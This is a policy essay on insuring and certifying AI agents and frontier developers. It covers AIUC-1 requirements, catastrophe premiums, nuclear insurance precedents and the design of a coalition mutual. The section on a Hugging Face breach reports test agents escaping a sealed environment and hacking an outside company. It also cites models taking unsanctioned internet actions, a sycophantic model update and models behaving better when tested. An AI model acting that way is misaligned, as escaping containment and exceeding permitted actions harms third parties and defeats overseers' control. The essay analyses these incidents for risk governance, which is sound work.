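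Older policies that do not mention AI cover most agents' mistakes, but insurers are rewriting those policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has a new form that lets insurers write general liability policies excluding bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The form took effect on 1 January 2026. In July, the office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

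Some insurers want to exclude far more. W.R. Berkley proposed to bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of a plaintiff's unproven allegation. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. However, a filing only gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

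Other insurers now cover AI explicitly. CFC did so across seven product lines in June 2026. Munich Re's product pays when a model's accuracy falls below a level agreed in advance. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use a third party's service, such as ChatGPT. AXA XL's wording may therefore not cover a shop that buys an agent from a software company.

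The published coverage limits are small. In mid-2026, CSIS reported limits of $25 million per customer for Armilla and $50 million for AIUC. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million in October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported cover. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry does not yet have enough capacity (capital that insurers are willing to risk) for model providers. He told the *Financial Times* that insurers could not afford a provider's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

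### One fault, thousands of claims

In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because it had made the model sycophantic. If the update had made customer-service agents grant any refund a caller asked for, every seller using the model would have had the same fault at once. AIUC repeats its tests quarterly, so each seller would have had about a 1-in-13 chance of being retested that week. The tests would have missed the fault at most of the certified sellers that used the model.

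AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that provide the underlying models. Under requirement E006, the seller of an agent must check its model provider's data handling, security and legal compliance, but need not check how the provider tests updates before releasing them. Even if it did, a small seller would have little power to make OpenAI change its testing.

The insurance may leave out the same harms as the standard. Trout and colleagues advise carriers to "exclude currently uninsurable accumulation risks" and give failures of upstream model providers as their example. They describe exclusions and low limits as "blunt (but effective)", and want insurers to replace them with better models of how losses spread. The advice makes sense for an insurer that wants to stay solvent, but a business could buy a certified, insured agent and still have no test or coverage for one of the most likely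 causes of a very large loss. It is unclear whether AIUC's own policies follow this advice.

If the policy excludes the loss, the seller can try to recover it from the model provider. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other providers offer comparable terms. Suppose a seller pays $300,000 a year for a model, and a faulty update leads the seller's agents to grant $6 million of wrongful refunds. Even if the provider accepts the blame, the seller recovers at most $300,000, and the seller and the shops using its agents bear the other $5.7 million.

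Many sellers keep a backup model from another provider, which limits the damage when a provider's service goes down. The backup helps much less when a model keeps running but gives wrong answers, because the seller won't switch until someone notices the errors.

The standard is more useful when the certified product itself is the shared cause of many losses. Researchers found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Adversarial tests can find flaws like this before criminals do, and one repair then protects every customer. Certifying a platform such as ElevenLabs could prevent many losses at once. The insurance would help less if the tests missed a flaw, because all the agents on the platform might have to share one policy limit.

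AIUC-1's tests also examine one agent at a time, but some failures appear only when agents interact. A purchasing agent and a sales agent might each work well alone but drive a price to an absurd level when they negotiate. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time, so AIUC would have little research to base a test on.

### What the standard asks about catastrophic misuse

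Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters that cost less than $50 billion and virtually none above that. They put American losses at tens of billions of dollars from the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage, about $150 billion from the attacks of 11 September 2001 and about $20 trillion from COVID-19. Governments would have to provide most of the cover for losses above $50 billion, and no institution could insure against human extinction.

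Two of AIUC-1's 49 requirements deal directly with misuse on this scale, both in the society domain. F001 requires guardrails against using an agent in cyberattacks, and F002 requires guardrails against catastrophic misuse, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Published accounts disagree on whether a seller can meet these requirements with documents alone. LatticeFlow AI says the guardrails must be "implemented and documented", but CompliancePoint words the requirement as "implement or document". In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser says that documentation alone can satisfy the judgement-based requirements in the safety and society domains. Mindgard says that security, safety and reliability require adversarial testing as well as documents, but does not include society. Mindgard seems closer to the truth about safety, since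 three safety requirements call for outside tests, though neither society requirement does.

Even the stricter wording requires the seller to show only that it has a guardrail, not how often the guardrail works. For example, the seller of a coding agent might give the auditor the settings of a filter that blocks requests for ransomware. An attacker could still get the code by splitting the request into ten harmless-looking pieces, but F001 does not require anyone to test this. Requirement C012 calls for outsiders to test for cyberattacks every three months if the seller lists them among its high-risk outputs, but a seller that expects to do badly could leave them off the list. AIUC may also include such attacks in its own tests, but F001 and F002 do not require it to.

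Light requirements are reasonable for an agent that answers questions about refunds, because its seller can do little about what the underlying model knows. They are less reasonable for a coding agent, which a criminal could use to do real damage. Insurers are also unlikely to press for stricter requirements, since Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse.

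### What a premium reveals about a catastrophe

In theory, a high premium shows everyone that a developer is dangerous. Weil, who favours compulsory insurance, concedes that premiums do not do this for tail risks, meaning very rare losses too large for the insurer to pay. An insurer cannot lose more than its capital, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a loss that would bankrupt it from one a thousand times larger.

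Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of capital covers two developers. Each has a 1-in-100 chance per year of causing a $100 million accident, which costs the insurer an average of $1 million a year per developer. The second developer also has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. This adds $100 million a year to the expected harm to the public, but only $100,000 to the insurer's expected payments, because the insurer can pay at most $1 billion. Before expenses and profit, fair premiums would be $1 million and $1.1 million, so the second developer would pay only 10% more even though its expected harm is about 100 times as large.

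A policy limit further weakens the premium's signal about catastrophic risk. If each developer had a $50 million policy, the ordinary accident would account for $500,000 of the premium and the catastrophe for $5,000. An underwriter could easily misjudge the ordinary accident's share by more than $5,000.

An insurer that fears bankruptcy can protect itself more cheaply by excluding catastrophes from everyone's policies than by refusing to cover a dangerous developer. The public would learn something about that developer's risk from a refusal, but it can't learn from a blanket exclusion which developer is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

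Nuclear insurance gives some reason for optimism. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that each reactor had about a 1 in 400 chance of a serious accident per year. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude, whereas a government report of the time had estimated 1 in 20,000. The insurers had good reason to get the frequency right, because even a moderately serious accident could cost them a large claim. They had less reason to work out how much worse an accident could get after their payout reached its limit. A premium for an AI developer could be similarly informative if the failures that lead to catastrophes also cause smaller, insured accidents.

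### Whether the same precautions prevent both

Weil argues that precautions against ordinary harms often reduce the risk of catastrophe too. His examples are better security against model theft, stronger containment during testing and use, and closer monitoring of what agents do. A sealed test environment that stops an agent from breaking into one company's server could also stop it from copying itself across the internet. An insurer that demands such containment to avoid ordinary claims would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

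The insurer would require only precautions that prevent more in claims than they cost. Suppose better containment prevents $10 million a year in expected insured losses and $200 million in expected catastrophic losses that nobody insures. If containment cost $8 million a year, the insurer would have reason to require it, and the public would get the protection against catastrophe for free. If it cost $30 million, the insurer would not require it, even though society would be $180 million a year better off with it.

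Some precautions help prevent ordinary claims or catastrophes, but not both. A groundedness filter that catches false refund promises does nothing to prevent a biological attack, and screening questions about pathogens prevents few ordinary claims. The overlap is greater for an insurer of frontier developers, which could set conditions on security and containment, than for AIUC, whose clients mostly build products on other companies' models. Records of agents' actions and restrictions on their tools are probably AIUC's most useful contribution here.

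Insurance could even discourage developers from taking a useful precaution, which is testing models for dangerous abilities. These tests can cause accidents, and an insurer that charged heavily for risky ones might lead a developer to run fewer. Claims would fall, but the developer would know less about what its models could do.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Agents reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently looking for information that would help them on the test. CSIS reports that neither this breach nor similar ones that summer caused substantial harm.

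Weil uses the incident to support his argument about overlap, because a much graver accident could also begin with weakened safeguards and failed containment. Smaller failures of this kind now appear to be fairly common. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. An insurer could learn from failures that frequent, but they have cost so little that an insurer looking only at past claims would still have had little reason to demand better containment.

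AIUC-1 would not have applied, because it certifies agents in commercial use and OpenAI was running an internal test. A certificate held by Hugging Face would not have helped either, because it would have covered an agent the company offered, not the systems the intruders entered. The table shows what the most relevant requirements would have meant if OpenAI had applied them to its test anyway.

| Requirement | What it asks | What it would have meant in the test |
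|---|---|---|
| B006, unauthorised actions | Restrict the agent to actions that fit its declared purpose | The most relevant, since breaking into an outside company was not part of the task |
| B008, deployment environment | Protect the environment with access controls and encryption | Useful in principle, but the agents exploited a flaw nobody knew about |
| C002, tests before deployment | Test the system for each category of risk | OpenAI was already testing; the requirement does not say how to contain a test |
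| D003, unsafe tool calls | Block actions beyond the agent's intended scope | Hard to apply when the task is hacking, unless the limits are very precise |
| E015, logs | Record what the agent does | Helpful to investigators, but gives the victim no right to see the records |
| F001, misuse in cyberattacks | Put guardrails against hacking in place | Of little use, because OpenAI had switched safeguards off to measure the models' full ability |

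Several of these requirements address the right problem, but none specifies how a developer should contain a dangerous test. A standard for products on sale has little reason to include such a rule. Weil's compulsory insurance and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, however, would both reach a developer's internal work.

The incident also left unclear who would pay if a similar breach did serious damage. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it would have to rely on its own insurance or sue. A review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check how their cyber policies define "user". If the definition covers only employees and contractors, a policy may not pay for damage a rogue agent causes. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed to either when CSIS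 wrote about the incident.

Weil proposes that courts respond to near misses by awarding punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe a developer's practices nearly caused. If a breach did $1 million of damage but carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, a court could add $100 million to the award, which would give the developer a strong reason to improve its containment before anything worse happened. The court would first have to estimate that chance, and if it settled on 1 in 10 million instead, the extra award would be only $100,000.

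## A certificate or a pledge as the condition for joining a coalition

Suppose that to join a coalition of AI developers, a company has to promise to test its models' hacking ability only in a sealed environment. A careless developer can sign that promise as easily as a careful one. The promise helps tell them apart only if careless developers would find it hard to keep or expensive to break.

Five tests of an entry criterion follow from this:

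1. Authorship: the developer bound by the criterion did not write it.
2. Visibility: outsiders can observe whether the developer complies.
3. Cost: a developer that fails loses something it values.
4. Amendment: the developer cannot loosen the criterion alone.
5. Equal treatment: the coalition judges every applicant alike.

A developer that writes its own rule will probably choose one it already meets. If it can also amend the rule without anyone else's approval, it can avoid every penalty by changing the rule whenever it is about to break it. Equal treatment matters because a developer that fears losing customers by delaying a release will accept the delay more readily if its rivals must accept it too.

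The five tests measure only the credibility of a criterion, so a coalition also has to check whether the criterion covers the dangerous part of a developer's work. A rule that every member must have working fire extinguishers in its offices could pass all five tests without making AI safer.

### Pledges that developers write

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

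Anthropic didn't need anyone's consent for this change, so the pledge failed the amendment test. One argument for the change is that if a careful developer pauses while its rivals carry on, the most capable models may come from less careful companies. But a rule that bound every developer would remove this objection to pausing, so the episode also supports a common entry criterion.

California's S.B. 53 gives such pledges a little legal force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any material change. The maximum penalty is $1 million. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

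In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the developer. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026). An embedded evaluator could see training runs and failed experiments that a certifier of finished products would not.

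The size of the gain depends on the evaluator's contract. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant outsiders access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the scope, timing and outcome of an assessment. Suppose an evaluator discovers ten days before a launch that the test environment leaks. If the contract lets her tell the coalition, the developer could lose its membership. If a confidentiality clause stops her, outsiders learn nothing, and the developer can hire someone else next year.

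The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does better on equal treatment because all six signatories accepted the same terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A signatory that dismissed its auditor would risk displeasing the administration, which matters to companies that sell to the government. But an administration can be lenient with one company and harsh with another.

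#### What pledges do well

Developers know their own systems best, and Trout concedes that virtually all the relevant expertise is in the industry. A researcher who notices that a model behaves better when it detects a test can get her employer to adopt a rule about it within weeks, while a standards committee might not hear of the problem for months.

Pledges can also cover training and internal use, which AIUC-1 leaves out. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a promise about how OpenAI runs such tests would have addressed the danger more directly than any certificate for a product on sale. And a pledge can go beyond the minimum that a group of competitors would accept.

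A coalition could keep these advantages by auditing pledges as well as setting its own minimum. Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to check a company's claims about itself and to judge the company against outside standards. The coalition could also require a year's notice before a member loosened a pledge. Under that rule, Anthropic's commitment to pause would have stayed in force until February 2027 even if Anthropic had given notice on the day it rewrote the policy. Its rivals would have had a year to match the commitment.

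### An AIUC-type certificate

| Test | Anthropic's scaling policy | White House accord | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Fails | Partly passes; the companies share responsibility for the terms with the White House | Mostly passes, though sellers of agents advise on the standard |
| Visibility | Depends largely on the company's own reports | Depends on what the external auditor may publish | The certificate is public, but failed tests are not |
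| Cost | Reputation and small legal penalties | Reputation and official goodwill | Possible loss of sales and insurance |
| Amendment | Fails | Weak; a company can stop complying | Passes for the seller, but AIUC can loosen the standard |
| Equal treatment | Binds one company | One text for six companies | Same requirements in a given quarter, but each seller chooses the scope |

The certificate's main advantage over a pledge is that the company being judged cannot rewrite the standard. However, AIUC can still change the standard, and it earns fees from the companies it certifies, so a coalition would need some assurance that AIUC would not relax a requirement that an important customer had failed.

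A coalition of companies that sell customer-service agents could reasonably require AIUC-1 certification for membership. A small seller that lost its certificate might lose its insurance and several large customers. Members could share reports of new attacks with each other, since all of them would have shown they could protect the information. Trout and colleagues expect the insurance market for agents to test ways of insuring the tail risks of model developers, and certificates could likewise start with agent sellers and extend to model developers.

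For frontier developers, the certificate puts too little money at stake and covers the wrong activities. AIUC offers each customer $50 million of insurance, which is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. A developer could also certify its coding agent while a more capable model was escaping from a test environment elsewhere in the company, so the coalition could admit a dangerous member whose certificate was accurate.

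### How US nuclear operators tied insurance to inspection

The closest precedent for using insurance as an entry criterion comes from US nuclear operators, which created two bodies after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants, and the mutual insurer Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells policies only to INPO members.

INPO inspects each plant, grades it and recommends improvements. It also shares the best practices it finds with other operators. NEIL uses the grades in underwriting and in setting premiums. In a hypothetical example, a plant with an average grade pays $4 million a year, one with a top grade pays 10% less and one with a poor grade pays 20% more. The plant with the poor grade would then pay $1.2 million a year more than the plant with the top grade.

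An idle reactor can cost its owner about that much in a single day, so a manager tempted to put off repairs that would close the plant for ten days would need a stronger incentive than the premium. Some of the pressure came from other operators, who feared that another accident would turn the public against all of them. Much of the rest came from the federal regulator, which can revoke a plant's licence. Trout recounts that INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by passing damaging information to the regulator.

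#### Why operators could not leave

Federal rules generally require $1.06 billion of property insurance for each reactor site, or as much as the private market offers if that is less. The money pays to stabilise and clean up the site after an accident. In *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (2007), a letter to the regulator, the Texas operator STP Nuclear Operating Company met its duty to report this insurance by submitting its NEIL policies.

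An operator could satisfy the rules by proving that it had equivalent financial protection, but there was hardly anywhere else to buy it. According to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), the rating agency AM Best found that NEIL underwrites essentially all property insurance for US nuclear utilities. In June 2026 AM Best still described NEIL's position as exclusive. An operator that left INPO would have lost its NEIL cover. Since it could not move its reactor abroad, it would then have had to find about $1 billion of protection from another source and explain itself to the body that licensed the reactor.

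#### How far the precedent carries over

INPO does poorly on visibility because the public cannot see its inspection reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the regulator to withhold them from campaigners. INPO does only moderately well on authorship, since the industry founded it and pays for it. The arrangement still seems to have worked, perhaps because the people who could punish a bad operator could see its grades. Government inspectors also gave the public a separate check. A coalition of AI developers without such a regulator would have to publish more than INPO does.

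Shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. Trout describes how the owner of the Three Mile Island plant sued its manufacturer, and evidence against both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did. The other owners wanted to end the public trial because they feared bad publicity, which was also why they inspected each other.

NEIL mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the income they lose while a plant is closed. American Nuclear Insurers covers their liability to the public. So the precautions NEIL demanded usually protected something the operator already wanted to protect. A runaway AI model, however, might do enormous damage to strangers without damaging the developer's own data centres.

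Competition is probably the largest difference between nuclear utilities and AI developers. Most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they could close a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a less careful competitor, and they could often recover the cost of safety through regulated prices. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers permanently.

The nuclear record contains a warning about when members should pay. From 1975, federal law made operators contribute to the costs of a major accident at any plant, but only after it happened. They formed no effective body to police each other until after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums to their mutual in advance. Trout thinks advance payment helped focus their attention. That is plausible, but operators had also just seen a reactor partly melt, so the history cannot show how much the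 premiums contributed.

### What would bring in a holdout

A coalition gains much less if one frontier developer stays out, even a well-meaning one. Suppose six developers each have a 5% chance of mistakenly judging a dangerous model safe, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can release the model, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Trout calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse," a philosophers' term for how a mistaken action becomes more likely as more people can act alone.

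Insurance by itself gives a large developer little reason to join. OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million in October 2025 was at most 1.5% of its annualised revenue, which passed $20 billion that year. Unnamed sources cited in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) put revenue at nearly $70 billion a year by September 2026. If the cover limit had not changed, it would then have been less than two days' revenue.

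These developers are far larger than they were in mid-2025, when Trout assessed them and put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion. An insurer's threat to withdraw a $300 million policy might have worried Anthropic then, but it would hardly do so now.

#### Self-insurance and captives

A rich developer can also set money aside for accidents or put it into its own captive insurer. People in the industry told Trout that carriers might charge 6–10% of the limit for a catastrophe policy of a few hundred million dollars. If a developer could buy $2 billion of cover at those rates, it would pay $120–200 million a year. If it instead held $2 billion in safe bonds and earned 4 percentage points less than by investing the money in its business, it would give up $80 million a year. A 1 in 100 chance of losing it all would add $20 million in expected losses. The captive would be cheaper,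 and the developer could avoid inspections it didn't want.

Trout's proposed mandate would bar developers from using captive insurers, but without a mandate no one can stop them from doing so. Cheaper cover would also do least to attract overconfident developers, the ones a coalition most needs.

#### Customers, lenders and governments

A hypothetical developer outside the coalition, with $60 billion of annual revenue, would have to pay $200 million in premiums and $100 million for audits and safeguards to join. Joining would also delay a new model by two months, which would cost it $1 billion in profit. In return it would get $2 billion of cover with an expected payout of $20 million a year, so it would stay out.

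Now suppose that customers who provide 5% of the developer's revenue, or $3 billion, will buy only from members. If half of that revenue is profit, staying out would cost the developer $1.5 billion, so it joins. Governments and banks are the obvious customers to start with, because they already impose conditions on their suppliers. But the pressure needed to make a developer join rises as others join, because a lone holdout can release its model while all its rivals wait.

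Lenders could add to the pressure. Trout and colleagues recount that insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and major construction projects stopped because their bank loans required that cover. Banks that finance data centres could likewise require borrowers to stay in the coalition. The coalition might even be unwilling to expel a developer, because doing so could halt construction across the country.

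#### Developers outside the United States

An American law could reach foreign developers that sell to American customers. It would have little power over a company that sells nothing in the United States, and even less over one that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download.

A foreign developer might also refuse to show its weaknesses to an insurer that its American competitors own. It could instead join a different mutual that accepts the same certificate. Nuclear power is again a model. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* describes operators insuring through national pools or through mutuals, including NEIL and, in Europe, EMANI and ELINI. Separate insurers would let each country keep control of its own money and secrets, provided certifiers applied the standard equally strictly everywhere.

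### A design for frontier developers

A coalition modelled on the nuclear arrangement could have one organisation write the standard, several others certify developers against it, and a mutual insurer admit only the developers that pass. The figures below are invented.

#### The standard and its owner

A non-profit body would own the standard, which would cover the whole company, including training, internal use, security against theft and the containment of dangerous tests. Developers would propose requirements and comment on drafts, but customers, insurers and representatives of the public would hold most of the votes. The body could tighten a requirement within 30 days after a serious incident, but it would need a two-thirds majority and a year's notice to loosen one.

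A small levy on premiums would pay for the body's work. Its income would not depend on how many developers passed.

#### The certifiers

The standards body would assign certifiers to developers and pay them a fixed fee from a common fund. For tests of catastrophic risk, three certifiers would work separately, and at least two would have to approve the model. If each had a 5% chance of passing a dangerous model and their errors were independent, the chance that at least two passed it would be about 0.7%. The real chance would be higher, because certifiers who use the same methods will tend to miss the same problems.

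Brundage and colleagues recommend letting companies correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions, and publishing a summary that leaves out sensitive details. The coalition could adopt both rules. The full report would go to the mutual and the government.

#### The mutual

Suppose six developers each contribute $2 billion of capital, about 3% of a year's revenue for OpenAI or Anthropic, and each receives $10 billion of liability cover. The mutual starts with $12 billion, enough to pay one full claim. A developer that wanted the same protection from a captive insurer would have to supply all $10 billion itself.

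Two full claims in one year would total $20 billion, leaving the mutual $8 billion short. If each developer had a 1-in-100 chance per year of a full claim and the risks were independent, this would happen about once in 700 years. But one new method of attack could cause disasters at several developers at once. AM Best has noted a similar weakness in NEIL, which would come under financial stress after two full-limit losses. The mutual could reserve the right to collect another $2 billion from each of the four unaffected members, which would exactly cover the shortfall.

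Premiums would depend on the certifiers' grades, at perhaps $120 million a year for a good grade, $200 million for an average one and $320 million for a poor one. A developer with an average grade would save $80 million a year in premiums by spending $50 million on an improvement that earned it a good grade. That saving is too small to justify a delay costing $1 billion, so the mutual would have to rely on the threat of suspension to enforce its most expensive demands.

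A developer would need a current certificate to join the mutual, and the mutual's charter would prevent members from waiving that rule. A developer that lost its certificate would have a fixed period to regain it before the mutual suspended its membership. For a year after suspension, the mutual would keep paying victims and recover the money from the developer, so that the public would not lose protection just when an accident had become more likely.

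#### Setting premiums without a claims record

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a way to use developers' knowledge even though they have an interest in understating their own risks. The government would indemnify developers for disasters that private insurers cannot cover and charge them a compulsory fee for each large training run. It would base the fee on a survey of experts, including the developers themselves.

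The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. For example, if 40% of experts put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, but the experts had predicted on average that only 25% would, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to be honest too.

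The mutual could use such a survey to set premiums, ignoring each developer's answers about itself. A developer's competitors would still have a reason to exaggerate its risks to raise its premium. Trout therefore wants independent experts to make up the vast majority of respondents, with heavy fines for collusion. The method has had few practical tests, so the mutual should probably start by using it to check the certifiers' grades.

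#### The government's layer

Some disasters would cost far more than $10 billion. US nuclear law divides such losses into three layers. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the operators together pay about the next $13 billion, and the government provides the rest of the protection. A government that did the same for AI could demand security and transparency in return. It could also run classified tests that no private certifier could, such as tests of a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, and give summary scores to the mutual.

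The government should avoid copying the old nuclear indemnity fee, which it calculated by multiplying a reactor's maximum power by a fixed rate. Operators could reduce that fee by building a smaller reactor, but not by running it more safely.

### Where the design could fail

The mutual would have the most trouble enforcing its standard when its most important member failed to meet it. If one of six equal members left, each remaining member's share of the costs would rise by 20%. The other five would be tempted to give the failing developer another three months to comply, and then another three. NEIL could be stricter because it had dozens of members and a federal regulator was watching. Putting the admission rule in the charter would help, but the members could still press the standards body to change the standard.

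Liability law might give a single insurer for all frontier developers another reason to keep the standard low. When courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often compare its behaviour with what is normal in the industry. The insurer might oppose a new precaution because once one developer adopted it, courts could blame the others for not doing so. Trout expects such an insurer to bring careless developers up to the industry's standard but to have less interest in raising the standard itself. Strict liability would remove this problem because courts would not need to make the comparison.

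Ordinary insurers could not easily replace a mutual that failed. Trout expects them to stop offering enough cover somewhere above $500 million. He suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to create a joint underwriting association if they refuse. This is a pool that the state can compel insurers to join. It would charge more than a mutual, so developers would have a reason to form the mutual themselves. The threat requires legislation, however, and a coalition that depends on it is only partly voluntary.

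#### Antitrust law

A standard can protect its authors from competition as well as the public from accidents. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered a vote on whether to permit plastic conduit for electrical wiring under the National Electrical Code. Steel producers had recruited 230 people to join the fire-safety association that wrote the code and vote against plastic. They won by 394 votes to 390, and the Court upheld a finding that the largest steel producer had broken antitrust law. Frontier developers could similarly favour requirements that suit their own models and exclude a start-up with a safer design. Giving outsiders most of the votes would reduce this danger.

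The mutual would also face limits under federal antitrust law. The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts the business of insurance from much of that law where states regulate it, but not when insurers engage in boycotts, coercion or intimidation. *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993) shows how a safety condition could become a boycott. States and private plaintiffs accused insurers and reinsurers of conspiring to reduce the protection in standard liability policies, including cover for pollution.

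The Supreme Court held that insurers who jointly refuse to sell a policy without certain terms are not engaged in a boycott under the Act. They may be if they also refuse unrelated business to force the other side to accept those terms. The Court found that the plaintiffs had alleged enough refusals of unrelated business for their case to continue. It also let them sue reinsurers in London, because the alleged conspiracy was meant to affect the American market and did.

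The mutual could thus refuse catastrophe cover to a developer without a certificate at fairly low legal risk. It would run a serious legal risk if it persuaded other insurers to refuse that developer property or employee insurance, although this would be much more effective against a holdout. If the developers formed the mutual under the Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986, which lets similar businesses insure each other across state lines, they also could not exclude an applicant solely to gain a competitive advantage.

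An agreement among members to delay new models would be even riskier because it concerns the products they sell, not their insurance, and a court could treat it as competitors restricting supply. Congress could exempt such agreements, but the exemption would also let a few companies hold back products for commercial reasons while claiming to act for safety. A public official would therefore need to approve each delay and set its end date.
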